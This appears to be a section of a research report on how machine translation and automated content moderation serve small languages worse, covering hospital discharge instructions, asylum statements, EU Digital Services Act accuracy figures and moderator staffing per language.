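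Translation quality also depends on direction. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe translation systems they built at Meta for more than 1,600 languages, and report that models can often understand a small language but not write it. People rated the translations on a scale where 5 is perfect. Translations from better-resourced into low-resource languages averaged 1.61 for the strongest earlier systems and 2.99 for Meta's new ones. In the opposite direction, the averages were 2.69 and 3.26.

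They also estimate that their best model conveys the core meaning of most sentences when it translates into English from about 440 languages, twice as many as Meta's previous system. Only about 130 languages reached the level they call good, roughly the same number as before. Both figures are based on Bible verses and an automatic score converted to the human scale. Religious text is among the material most likely to exist in small languages, so the model would probably translate a clinic letter or a text message less well.

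A speaker of a small language therefore faces two risks. Text she reads, such as medical instructions, may be mistranslated from English, which is the harder direction. Officials and moderators may also misunderstand her when they rely on English translations of her words.

### Health instructions

The Seattle researchers divided 34 sets of real instructions into 148 passages. Professional translators graded the machine and human versions without knowing which was which.

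| Language | Machine passages with errors affecting care | Professional passages with such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

Errors that graders put in this class included "test tube" for a child's feeding tube and "changes in poetry" for "changes in sensation" after surgery. The translation of another passage omitted the instruction to take rescue medication.

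Chinese has far more text online than Vietnamese but did worse, so the amount of online text does not fully explain the order of the languages. Martos and colleagues point to how much English and Chinese grammar differ. The graders for Chinese may also have been stricter, since they found more errors in the professional translations too.

The hospital had chosen a Microsoft system built only for translation, because staff feared that a large language model would invent content. That choice may have made its translations somewhat less accurate. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, on 100 real sets of instructions in Boston. Physicians and interpreters found all the Spanish translations acceptable and queried only a regional word for concussion.

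In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) compared three tools on four sets of instructions. Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot each produced potentially harmful text in two of the Albanian sets and one of the Portuguese, while ChatGPT-4 produced none. Four sets are too few to show that any tool is safe, but the result suggests that a better model can narrow the gap. Neither study included a language as poorly served as Somali.

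A patient reading a whole leaflet is more likely to encounter an error than the accuracy rate for single sentences suggests. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Google Translate was accurate for 94% of Spanish emergency instructions and 55% of Armenian ones. If those rates applied to each sentence and errors were independent, a six-sentence leaflet would be error-free 69% of the time in Spanish and 3% of the time in Armenian.

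Speech is harder still to translate, because people hesitate and lose track of what they were saying. In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (2026), Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues read 14 short extracts from what doctors had said to patients into the app, for translation into six languages. Other translators put the results back into English, and a clinician judged whether any error mattered medically. The app made medically significant errors in 28 of 84 translations, and trained interpreters did so in four. The app made them in eight of the 14 Burmese translations and seven of the Swahili, compared with two each in Spanish and Vietnamese. In one extract, the advice to do something every morning "even if you don't have a headache" came back as "if you don't have a headache every morning".

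Fourteen extracts per language give only a rough estimate of each rate, and the translation back into English may have introduced some errors. The comparison with people is also less clear in Amharic, where the app made four medically significant errors and the interpreter made three. For some languages, the trained person a clinic can find may not be much more accurate than the software.

### Asylum claims

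Asylum officials compare an applicant's written statement with her later account, and a mismatch can count against her, so a translation error can make her seem to be lying. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes how a US court denied asylum to a Pashto-speaking refugee because her written application did not match her account. According to Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*, machine translation had changed every "I" in her statement to "we". Respond, a network of volunteer and professional translators, also describes a survivor of domestic violence who wrote about abuse by "mi jefe", a colloquial Spanish term for a father. The software translated this as "my boss", and officials at first denied her claim. Respond says it won these cases only because its translators intervened.

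Context's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases*, which The Japan Times (2023) also carried, adds that AI translation turned names into months of the year and got time frames wrong. One Respond translator estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of his Afghan cases.

These accounts show how the harm happens but not how often. Nearly all come from Respond, which recommends human translators and also supplies them, and people tend to seek its help after something has gone wrong. The 40% figure is one person's estimate. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms linked to AI, lists the Pashto case as an alleged error by an unknown developer's system. Measuring the rate would require a random sample of applications, including those that succeeded.

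Asylum applicants bear the consequences of a bad translation and often have to pay to avoid one. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, puts certified translation at $20 to $50 a page and an interpreter at about $250 an hour. It also reports that 79% of Mandarin-speaking asylum seekers had a lawyer, but only 39% of those who spoke Kekchi, a Mayan language. A lawyer might notice that "my boss" makes no sense in a story about a family, so the people with the worst translations can also be the least likely to have someone to catch the errors.

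US and EU authorities have withdrawn or postponed some safeguards for people in immigration and asylum cases. In February 2025 the US immigration courts withdrew 2023 guidance on interpretation and translation, according to the law firm Miller Mayer. Johari (2026) observes that EU lawmakers postponed duties for high-risk AI in asylum decisions to December 2027 while the European Commission was promoting wider use of such tools.

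### Translation that nobody sees

Translation can also affect people who never asked for it. A platform may translate a post into English so that an English-language classifier or reviewer can judge it, while the person who wrote it sees only the decision. If the translation is wrong, appealing to a second reviewer who reads the same English text won't help.

Errors compound when a classifier works on machine-translated text, even if the translator and the classifier are both good. Suppose the translation keeps the abusive meaning of 80% of hateful posts, and the classifier catches 80% of hateful posts in English. Together they catch about 64%. The true figure could be lower, because slang, coded insults and deliberate misspellings are common in abuse and hard to translate.

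A leaked Facebook file showed that the company had used Google Translate to translate posts for its reviewers. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, by Lien and Vishwanath, used four borderline Mandarin posts from the file and the English translations that Facebook's reviewers would have seen. Mandarin speakers in Taiwan read the originals, people in the United States read the translations, and each person said whether each post broke rules against hate speech, violent content, nudity or sexual solicitation.

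| What the post meant | What the translation said | Who was more likely to see a violation |
|---|---|---|
| "You go die" | "Monkey" | Mandarin readers |
| "Devious woman" | "thief" | Mandarin readers |
| An insult calling performers hooligans when they undress | "When you don't have clothes, you're basically a thug" | Mandarin readers, but not significantly |
| "Dead Chung's fans" | "Die loyal fans" | English readers |

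The survey also included five harmless posts to check attention. Lien and Vishwanath dropped anyone who objected to two or more of them, leaving 175 of 274 English-language respondents and 88 of 100 Mandarin ones. (Their methods section instead gives a sample of 100 for the English survey.) The two groups differed far more than chance would explain when results were pooled over the four posts (z = −4.42, p < 0.001). Pooling hides part of the disagreement because the differences ran in opposite directions. On this evidence, a reviewer who relied on the translations would probably have left a death wish online and might have removed a milder post.

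The study cannot separate the effects of translation and culture, because Americans and Taiwanese may judge insults differently even when they understand them equally well. The researchers had written accurate English translations and could have settled this by showing them to a third group, but they did not. The pooled test also treats one person's four answers as independent. The four posts were chosen because they were borderline, so they cannot give an error rate for Mandarin. Still, nobody could recognise "You go die" in "Monkey", so part of the difference must come from the translation.

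The file dates from 2022, and newer moderation models can read many languages directly. They do not need posts translated into English first, but the problem may remain, since a model may still handle a language through what it learned from English. Platforms rarely disclose which posts they judge in translation.

### When the alternative is no translation

The best argument for unreviewed translation is that most people otherwise get no translation. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Martos and colleagues report that professional translation usually takes days, and 90 to 120 minutes at best. By then a family may have gone home. The review *Beyond translation* reports that even imperfect machine interpretation often reassures patients, while clinicians worry about its mistakes.

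A parent who can't read English may miss everything in English-only instructions, including the number to call in an emergency. Spanish instructions as good as a professional's are clearly better than English alone. Even a rough translation can help readers find the right clinic or understand that a letter is urgent, if they know it is rough and can ask questions.

The argument is much weaker when an error reads as a clear instruction. A family that cannot read an English leaflet knows that it does not understand and may call a relative or the hospital, but a family that reads "if you don't have a headache every morning" in fluent Burmese has no reason to call. Clinicians can be misled as well. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on voice translation in which health professionals thought they had achieved their goals in over 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the communication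 in only 54%.

When software replaces help that was available, such as a hospital interpreter, it should be compared with that help rather than with no translation at all. US health rules require human review of machine translation where accuracy is essential, but a busy clinic can easily skip it. In asylum cases, a bad translation can be worse than none, because officials treat it as the applicant's own words. They can ask for more information if a page is missing, but a translation that says "we" instead of "I" can make them doubt the applicant's honesty.

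There are often options besides a rough translation or none. A hospital could give the patient the machine translation immediately, with the English beside it, and have a translator check it the next day. The check would come too late for an error about the first night's medicine but would catch one about the following week's.

### Evidence that unreviewed translation is safe enough

A convincing test for a hospital would use its own documents, the exact software it plans to adopt, and graders who don't know which version came from a machine. It would count serious errors per document in each language and compare the counts with those for professional translations and for what patients receive now. Researchers should also ask patients to explain in their own words what they will do at home. An error matters less if patients recognize it, and an accurate translation is of little use if they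 don't understand it.

The sample has to be large because serious errors can be rare. If graders find none in 100 documents, as in the Boston study, the true rate could still be about 3%. A hospital that sends out 10,000 leaflets a year could then mislead up to 300 families about their care without having seen a serious error in testing. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 documents without a serious error. For Somali in Seattle, a handful of documents was enough to show that the system was not ready. A system that passes in Spanish may still fail in Somali, so each language needs its own test, as does each new version of the software.

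Asylum agencies could have qualified translators retranslate a random sample of statements, without seeing the first version, and count the differences over who did what, when and where. They could then check how many refusals relied on one of those differences. Platforms could test moderation by showing the same random posts to three groups of trained reviewers. One group would read the original, one a machine translation and one a careful human translation. The difference between the last two groups' decisions would isolate the errors that the software causes.

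## Whether published per-language figures measure reliability

Platforms' published figures for each language are a poor guide to how reliably they moderate it. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each of the EU's 24 official languages. For the first half of 2025, Facebook reported the share of automated removals that it later reversed. That share depends heavily on who appeals. Newer reports give accuracy, precision and recall, which are better measures. But of eight large social media platforms, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and the companies seem to have calculated the measures on very different sets of posts.

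### What platforms publish

The largest platforms report every six months. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the reports used to vary widely in format. Since 1 July 2025 every company has had to use the same machine-readable templates. The first reports in this format came out in February 2026, and a second round followed in August. An independent dashboard by Kieran Maynard combines the February reports of 33 services, including accuracy, precision and recall by language. It treats empty cells as zero or not applicable, so a surprising zero is worth checking against the company's own file.

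The Commission also runs a public database in which platforms file a "statement of reasons" for each moderation decision. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million of these statements, covering four months, and noted that platforms do not have to record the language of the post. Researchers can therefore count a platform's removals on a given day but cannot tell how many of the removed posts were in Latvian. Nor can they infer the language from the territory where a decision applied, because 99% of the decisions applied across the whole EU and its associated countries. Outsiders who want figures by language depend on totals that the companies calculate themselves.

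### Facebook's overturn rates

The overturn rate is the share of automated removals that a platform later reverses. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives the January to June 2025 rate for ordinary posts in each official EU language.

| Language | Overturn rate | Language | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | Latvian | 10.2% |
| Italian | 23.1% | Slovak | 9.8% |
| Spanish | 20.6% | Polish | 9.7% |
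| Dutch | 20.3% | Swedish | 9.7% |
| German | 18.5% | Greek | 9.1% |
| Czech | 16.6% | Lithuanian | 8.0% |
| Portuguese | 16.5% | Bulgarian | 6.9% |
| Danish | 16.2% | Croatian | 6.8% |
| French | 15.7% | Estonian | 6.4% |
| Hungarian | 14.3% | Irish | 6.3% |
| Finnish | 13.3% | Romanian | 6.0% |
| English | 10.7% | Slovenian | 5.9% |

If these figures were error rates, Facebook's software would make nearly four times as many mistakes per removal in Italian as in Slovenian. It would also do worse in Spanish and German than in Irish and Estonian, which have far less text to train on. That could be true if, for example, Facebook lets software remove only the most obvious violations in small languages. The figures could also differ this way if Italian and Spanish speakers appealed more often.

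The same report gives an overall overturn rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram, lower than the rate for any language in its table. An average cannot be lower than all of its parts, so the overall figure must include a great deal of material that the language table leaves out. Some of it is from Instagram, and much of the rest may be spam and other material that belongs to no particular language.

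Meta calls the rate a "directionally approximate" indicator of accuracy and warns that some reversals do not correct errors and some errors are never reversed. It also stopped counting reversals at the end of July 2025, so it counted them for almost seven months after a removal in early January but for only one month after a removal on 30 June.

### Why a low rate need not mean few mistakes

Suppose a platform's software removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages, and 200 of the removals in each language are mistakes. In the first language, half of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal successfully, so the platform restores 100 posts and reports an overturn rate of 10%. In the second, a tenth appeal successfully, so the platform restores 20 posts and reports a rate of 2%. The software is equally unreliable in both languages, but the published figures make it look five times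 better in the second.

For appeals alone to explain the difference between Italian and Slovenian, Italian speakers would have to win back wrongly removed posts about four times as often. Meta's figures for each rule suggest that a difference this large is plausible. Users complained about 23% of removals for bullying and harassment but fewer than 4% of removals for spam. These percentages are approximate, since some complaints concern posts removed in an earlier period. It is unknown whether appeals vary as much between languages as between rules, but there are reasons to expect some variation, since people must understand the notice, know that they can appeal and think it worth the trouble.

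The share of removed posts that are restored also depends on the mix of removals. After complaints, Facebook restored about 7.6% of the posts it had removed for nudity and 2.5% of those it had removed as hateful. If four fifths of the removals in one language were for nudity and one fifth for hate, and the proportions were reversed in another, their overall restoration rates would be 6.6% and 3.5%, even though the software could be equally reliable on each rule in both languages.

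The overturn rate also depends on the people or software that decide the appeals. A reviewer who barely knows the language may uphold a wrongful removal, which lowers the rate. Appeals against removals cannot reveal posts that the software missed, so a system that removed only exact copies of known spam would have a very low overturn rate even if it left every threat online.

Figures for appeals are easy to confuse with figures for removals. The European Commission says that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed under the DSA. On Facebook in the first half of 2025, about 35% of complaints about removed posts ended with the post restored, but those posts equalled only about 3% of all removals. Neither number is an error rate, because nobody checked the removed posts that drew no complaint.

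A high overturn rate is still informative. If most of the restored posts had been wrongly removed, at least about a fifth of Facebook's automated removals in Italian were mistakes. A low rate is much less informative because it could result from good software or from users who have given up on appeals.

### The first reports in a common format

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the February reports of eight platforms with 630 million statements of reasons from the six months they cover. The report templates include fields for accuracy, precision and recall in each official EU language. Facebook and Instagram supplied these figures for all 24 languages, and X for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke their figures down by country. Pinterest gave neither breakdown. The researchers suggest this is probably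 because its content is mostly visual.

The paper's account of LinkedIn is inconsistent. One passage says LinkedIn reported by language, covering 22 languages, and another says it reported by country. The first is more likely to be right because it gives a specific number and the paper elsewhere counts only three platforms that reported by country. Readers can check LinkedIn's own file before relying on either passage.

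Snapchat said that it generally doesn't track the language of posts and used countries as a stand-in. This is a rough substitute, because a figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German, and a figure for Ireland will be almost entirely English. Even figures for every official EU language would leave out many languages that people in the EU use every day, including Arabic and Turkish. Publicly available hate-speech detectors did badly on live tweets in both.

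Trujillo and colleagues also found many signs that the reports need more checking. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Snapchat reported 19.8 million actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database, which should match, holds only 0.7 million statements for them. Snapchat's parent company replaced its February report with a second version in April 2026, so figures copied in March may be out of date.

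Some of the inconsistencies are directly relevant to the required accuracy figures for each language, because those figures cover automated moderation and depend on what a company counts as automated. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues call for clearer definitions and for automatic checks before a report can be published.

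The researchers scored each platform's reporting from 1 to 5, but these scores are little help on the question of language. X received full marks for completeness, although its report covered seven of 24 languages.

### Accuracy of 1.00 with recall of 0.52

The table gives the platforms' overall figures, as Trujillo and colleagues collected them. The last column is calculated from the other three, as explained below.

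| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 2% or less |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | about 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
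| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | no share fits |

Facebook's software can have the accuracy of 1.00 shown in its row and still miss nearly half of the violations, because violations are rare. If one in 1,000 posts breaks a rule, a million posts contain 1,000 violations. With a recall of 0.52, the software catches 520 of them and misses 480. With a precision of 0.96, it also wrongly flags about 22 harmless posts. That makes about 502 mistakes in a million decisions, an accuracy of 99.95%, which rounds to 1.00.

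As in the earlier example of languages A and B, accuracy is therefore almost useless for comparing languages. If the software caught 80% of violations in one language and 20% in another, and flagged nothing wrongly, its accuracy would round to 1.00 in both.

Recall is the figure to compare, but only if the platforms measured it on similar posts. The three measures are linked by arithmetic, which makes it possible to check. TikTok's figures mean that for every 100 videos that break a rule, its system misses about 6.2 and wrongly flags about 2.3 others, or 8.5 mistakes in all. Its accuracy means that it makes 8.2 mistakes for every 100 videos tested. Both can hold only if about 96 of every 100 tested videos broke a rule. In general, the share of tested items that broke a rule is

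(1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision].

A sample of 100 ordinary videos would not contain 96 violations. The figures for TikTok, X and Pinterest seem to come mostly from items that software, users or reviewers had already picked out. A violation that none of them noticed would be missing from such a set, so it could not lower the recall. The figures for Facebook and Instagram are consistent with a broad sample of posts, which is a much harder test. TikTok's recall of 0.94 is therefore not evidence that it catches more violations than Facebook does, and Facebook may look worse partly because it measured more honestly.

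The calculation assumes that each company worked out all three measures on the same items. Snapchat cannot have done so, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 90%, whatever the share of violations, and it reported 84%. It may have averaged separate results for different countries or rules, and others may have done the same. YouTube's recall for user content also seems implausibly low. It would mean that the software catches fewer than two violations in 1,000, on a service that reported 30 million actions of its own against such content. It seems more likely that YouTube used a different definition of what the software should have caught.

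Facebook's precision of 0.96 raises another doubt because it is almost exactly what remains after subtracting the 4.1% overturn rate that Meta reported for Facebook and Instagram in the previous half-year. This may be a coincidence, but if Meta still counts every removal it has not reversed as correct, the new measure has the same flaw as the old one. The report could remove the doubt by stating who judged the posts and how Meta chose them.

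### How chance widens the gap between best and worst

Even well-designed tests exaggerate the difference between the best- and worst-served languages. Suppose a system makes mistakes on exactly 5% of posts in each of 24 languages, and testers check 400 posts in each. They should find about 20 mistakes per language, but by chance they will find more in some and fewer in others. The standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400, or about 1.1 percentage points. The highest and lowest of 24 such measurements usually lie about 3.9 standard errors apart, so the testers should expect a gap of about 4.2 points from chance alone. The best language would seem to have an error rate of about 3% and the worst about 7%, and someone could truthfully report that the measured rate was more than twice as high in one language as in another.

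Sabadin and colleagues simulated the same effect for a system with a true error rate of 10% in every language. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst language.

| Test items per language | 2 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The gap that arises by chance shrinks slowly as tests get larger. It widens with each added language, so full reporting puts a company at a disadvantage. In the example with a 5% error rate, a company that published figures for seven languages, as X did, would show a gap of about 2.9 points, compared with 4.2 for one that published figures for all 24.

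Chance can also make results appear to improve. The lowest-scoring language usually ranks last partly through bad luck, so its result will tend to improve in the next round even if the company changes nothing. A company that announced a special effort for its worst language each year could nearly always claim some success.

Analysts often estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw thousands of random samples from their own data, calculate the gap in each, and report the range that contains 95% of the results. This doesn't work for the gap between the best and worst languages. That gap is the highest rate minus the lowest, so it can't be negative, and chance inflates it in each new sample just as it did in the original data. In simulations with ten languages, Sabadin and colleagues found that the range never included zero when the true gap was zero. When the true gap was 10 points,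 the range included it only 64% to 76% of the time.

They recommend publishing the gap together with the size that chance would produce. To estimate the latter, analysts pool all the results, reassign them to the languages at random, keeping each language's number of items the same, and record the gap. Repeating this several thousand times gives the average gap to expect if every language were equally well served, and shows how often chance alone produces one at least as large as the real gap. The report should also give each language's error rate, number of items and margin of error, with particular attention to the worst-served language. Analysts who prefer a measure of spread across all languages can use a correction that Lum, Zhang and Bower proposed in 2022 for comparisons between groups.

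The correction can change a conclusion. Sabadin and colleagues applied it to their tests of guard models in eleven languages. The larger Qwen3Guard model had a gap of 11.2 points in the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged, but shuffling produced a gap of 11.6 on average, so there was no evidence that the model treated the languages differently on that measure. Its gap in missed implicit hate was 68.6 points, against 23.5 from shuffling, and was almost certainly real. The gaps from shuffling are large partly because the tests generate many sentences from a few templates. A model tends to get sentences from the same template right or wrong together, so 140 of them provide much less information than 140 unrelated posts.

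Testers need larger samples to detect smaller differences between languages. If most languages have an error rate of 10%, testers need about 200 items per language for an 80% chance of detecting a language with a 20% error rate, and about 800 for one with a 15% error rate. They need this many for each kind of error they compare. Measuring recall requires posts that break a rule, and these are rare enough that finding 800 in a small language could take a lot of labelling.

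The researchers' ties to Tuteliq matter little here, because the statistics don't depend on those ties and the researchers say statisticians already knew about both problems.

Meta calculates Facebook's overturn rates from all its automated removals instead of a sample. Chance would produce a gap as wide as the 18.8 points between Maltese and Slovenian only if each language had about 50 removals, and Facebook's software removed more than 19 million posts in the EU in those six months. The spread is almost certainly real, but it is unclear how much of it reflects the software and how much reflects who appeals and what they appeal about.

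### The case for precision, recall and prevalence

The strongest criticism of the DSA's figures comes from Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute, who used to produce such figures as a data scientist on the trust and safety team at the design company Canva. His paper *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* distinguishes operational metrics, such as removals and appeals, which count what a system did, from evaluation metrics, such as precision, recall and prevalence, which need a person to judge whether the system was right.

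In late 2024 Meta took action against 66.6 million items for nudity and sexual activity, roughly twice as many as in the quarter before. Users might have posted more pornography, or the software might have become better at finding it or begun to remove innocent posts. Appeals stayed level while successful appeals more than doubled, so Davy infers that wrongful removals rose at least somewhat. The figures don't show by how much, because many people whose innocent posts are removed never appeal.

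The same problem affects newer counts. Social Media Today (2026) found that Meta's DSA figures show about 19% fewer reports of hate speech on Facebook in the first half of 2026 than in the previous half-year. The site suggests that people may be using Facebook less. There may also have been less hate speech, or users may have become less likely to report it. Measuring the prevalence of hate speech would help to separate these explanations.

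Davy compares the missing information to criminology's "dark figure", the crimes that nobody reports to the police. Criminologists have to estimate that figure from surveys, but a platform has an easier task because it holds every post. Davy also links the measures to rights that the DSA is meant to protect. Recall shows how well a platform keeps users safe, and precision shows how far it restricts legitimate speech.

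Independent experts commissioned by Facebook made a similar request in 2019. They asked the company to publish precision and recall for both its software and its reviewers. They also asked for the rate at which appeals succeeded, but warned that such rates "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy". According to Davy, Facebook gave a non-committal reply, arguing that ambiguous cases would complicate these measures, although it already used them internally. Microsoft says that it also tracks precision, recall and over- and under-blocking for the filters in its search engine, Bing.

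The objection about ambiguity has some merit, especially for comparisons between languages. As the French functional tests and the Tigrinya and Somali tweets showed, native speakers disagree more often in some languages than in others about what is hateful. If reviewers are stricter in one language than in another, measured precision will differ even when the software behaves identically in both.

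Ambiguity is a reason to publish more, because platforms can measure how often reviewers disagree. Suppose three native speakers check 1,000 removed posts. They all agree that 850 broke a rule and that 50 did not, and they split on the other 100. The platform could report that its precision is between 85% and 95%, depending on how one counts the disputed posts. If the range in another language were 60% to 90%, readers would learn that the platform's rules are harder to apply in that language and that its software may also be worse there.

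Meta has since begun publishing a worldwide figure for enforcement precision, which it introduced in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Its latest Community Standards report gives precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026. Davy's complaint that Meta publishes no such estimate is therefore out of date. Part of the criticism of the DSA is also out of date, because the common templates now ask for precision and recall. But a worldwide average can hide much lower precision in languages with few removals.

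The worldwide figure gives a rough idea of how many mistakes appeals leave uncorrected. If that 9% rate also applied to the 23.8 million posts Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025, about 2.1 million of them would have been removed by mistake. Facebook restored 786,000 after users complained, just over a third of that number. The worldwide and EU figures cover different places and periods, so the true proportion could be quite different.

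Meta also reports prevalence by type of violation. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company is now using AI to help estimate how much rule-breaking content people see, and that its next reports will reflect this change. AI could make it affordable to measure prevalence in many more languages. But a model that misses implicit hate in Arabic when it moderates posts will probably also undercount it when it measures prevalence, so native speakers would still have to check a random sample of the model's judgements in each language.

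## Whether the gap comes from technical limits or from spending on staff and testing

Platforms decide how many reviewers each language gets, and the numbers they publish differ far more than the difficulty of the languages can explain. In 2024 X reported about 57 English-speaking moderators for every 1% of tweets that were in English, and about four Spanish-speaking moderators for every 1% that were in Spanish. Technical limits matter too, mainly because platforms need more reviewers when their detection software is weak. In a simulation of moderation on Twitter, preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech took about 1,100 reviewers for English and about 20,500 for seven other languages that together had roughly as many tweets.

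### Moderators relative to content

The DSA requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. Raw counts mean little because a language with more posts needs more moderators, so *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025), by Tonneau and colleagues, compared the counts with the amount of content in each language.

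The researchers averaged the numbers that six companies reported between mid-2023 and late 2024, and counted an EU language as having no moderators if a company did not list it. They could estimate the volume of content on two platforms, using the same 375 million tweets from one day in 2022 as the Twitter audit for X, and a random sample of about 26,000 videos for YouTube. They identified the languages with software and corrected its estimates using native speakers' judgements.

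Published figures for X illustrate the comparison. The counts below come from *Is There a Human in the Loop?* (2024), by the Danish government's Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy, and the shares of tweets come from the Twitter audit.

| Language | Moderators at X | Share of original tweets | Moderators per 1% of tweets | Compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61 | 0.7% | 87 | 153% |
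| English | 1,570 | 27.6% | 57 | 100% |
| French | 58 | 1.6% | 36 | 64% |
| Portuguese | 25 | 5.4% | 4.6 | 8% |
| Spanish | 25 | 6.7% | 3.7 | 7% |

The study's own averages are close to these figures. On X, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic received an average of 7.5% of English's allocation, and only German and Bulgarian received more than English. X had about as many moderators for Bulgarian as for Italian, although Italian had 78 times as much content.

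YouTube, by contrast, gave most EU languages proportionally more moderators than English, but Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic averaged 55% of English's allocation. These three languages do worse than English on both platforms, and most of their speakers live outside Europe.

The study estimates that about 16 million EU users of X lived in countries where the platform had no moderator for the national language, compared with about 8 million for LinkedIn and 7 million for Snapchat. X offered menus in Greek, Czech and Romanian without reporting any moderators for those languages. Many of these people post in other languages, so the 16 million figure overstates the harm. In these countries, an average of 31% of tweets were in the languages without moderators.

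The figures for Spanish and Portuguese are less certain than they look. DSA reports cover staff who serve the EU, so a company may leave out teams that work mainly for Latin America, while the study counted content from the whole world. Meta listed 147 Spanish-speaking reviewers in the reports that the Danish centre collected in 2024 and 3,045 a year later, when it noted that its Spanish teams provide global coverage. Most of that increase probably comes from a change in counting. A similar omission at X could account for much of its gap in Spanish, but X has never published figures that would show whether it does.

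Other problems with the counts affect every language. The Danish centre found that some platforms count a moderator who speaks three languages three times, and that none report what share of the content in each language they moderate. English totals may also include image reviewers who happen to work in English. Counts of zero are more reliable than the ratios, because a platform with Greek moderators has good reason to list them.

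### Meta's reviewers in 24 languages

Meta reported 7,932 reviewers for official EU languages on Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025. Spanish and Portuguese accounted for 5,199 of them, leaving 2,733 for the other 22 languages. The table compares the size of some of these teams with the number of Facebook users in the country where most of the language's EU speakers live.

| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users in main country | Reviewers per million users |
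|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 56 | 2.3 million | 24 |
| Slovak | 69 | 3.3 million | 21 |
| German | 635 | 32.9 million | 19 |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million | 9 |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 6 |
| Danish | 23 | 4.4 million | 5 |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 3 |
| Estonian | 3 | under 1 million | more than 3 |
| Maltese | 1 | under 1 million | more than 1 |
| Irish | 0 | 3.4 million | 0 |

Large languages do not always have more reviewers per user. Croatian has more than German, and Slovak has almost four times as many per user as Polish, a closely related language with far more text online. Technical difficulty cannot explain that difference. It could come from more harmful content in Slovakia, or from old contracts with outside firms, but Meta does not explain how it decides the size of each team.

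Meta's general explanation is that only some posts need a reviewer who reads the language. Its worldwide pool for the other posts has about 4,600 reviewers, more than the 22 smaller teams combined. Meta also has reviewers for languages without official EU status but does not publish how many. Having no Irish reviewers may do little harm, since nearly all Irish speakers also use English, but a threat written in Irish still needs a reviewer who can read it.

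The smallest teams cannot provide continuous cover. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. The Maltese, Estonian and Latvian teams are all smaller than that. Meta says it can move reviewers between teams in a crisis, but this does not help if the reviewers it moves cannot read the language.

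Other companies make different choices for the same language. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a follow-up in Danish by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that in late 2025 Snapchat had 21 Danish-speaking moderators per million Danish users, TikTok seven, Facebook and Instagram six between them, and YouTube three. LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had none. If Danish were simply too hard or too small to moderate, all the companies would struggle with it to a similar degree.

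### Fewer reviewers and more AI

In March 2026 Meta said it was beginning to deploy the more advanced AI enforcement systems it had tested the year before. Meta reported 7,932 reviewers for early 2025, about 7,700 in its next report and about 5,900 in its report for the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today, which compared the latest two reports. The site suggests that AI may be part of the reason for the drop, but Meta's figures do not establish this.

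The effect of a fall of 1,800 could vary greatly by language. In late 2025 Meta still had 4,884 reviewers for Spanish and Portuguese. If all the cuts came from those two teams, they shrank by more than a third and no other language lost reviewers, but many of the affected users would be in Latin America. If all the cuts came from the other 22 languages, those teams lost almost two thirds of their staff. A breakdown by language would show where the cuts fell, and the EU's reporting templates already cover the necessary figures.

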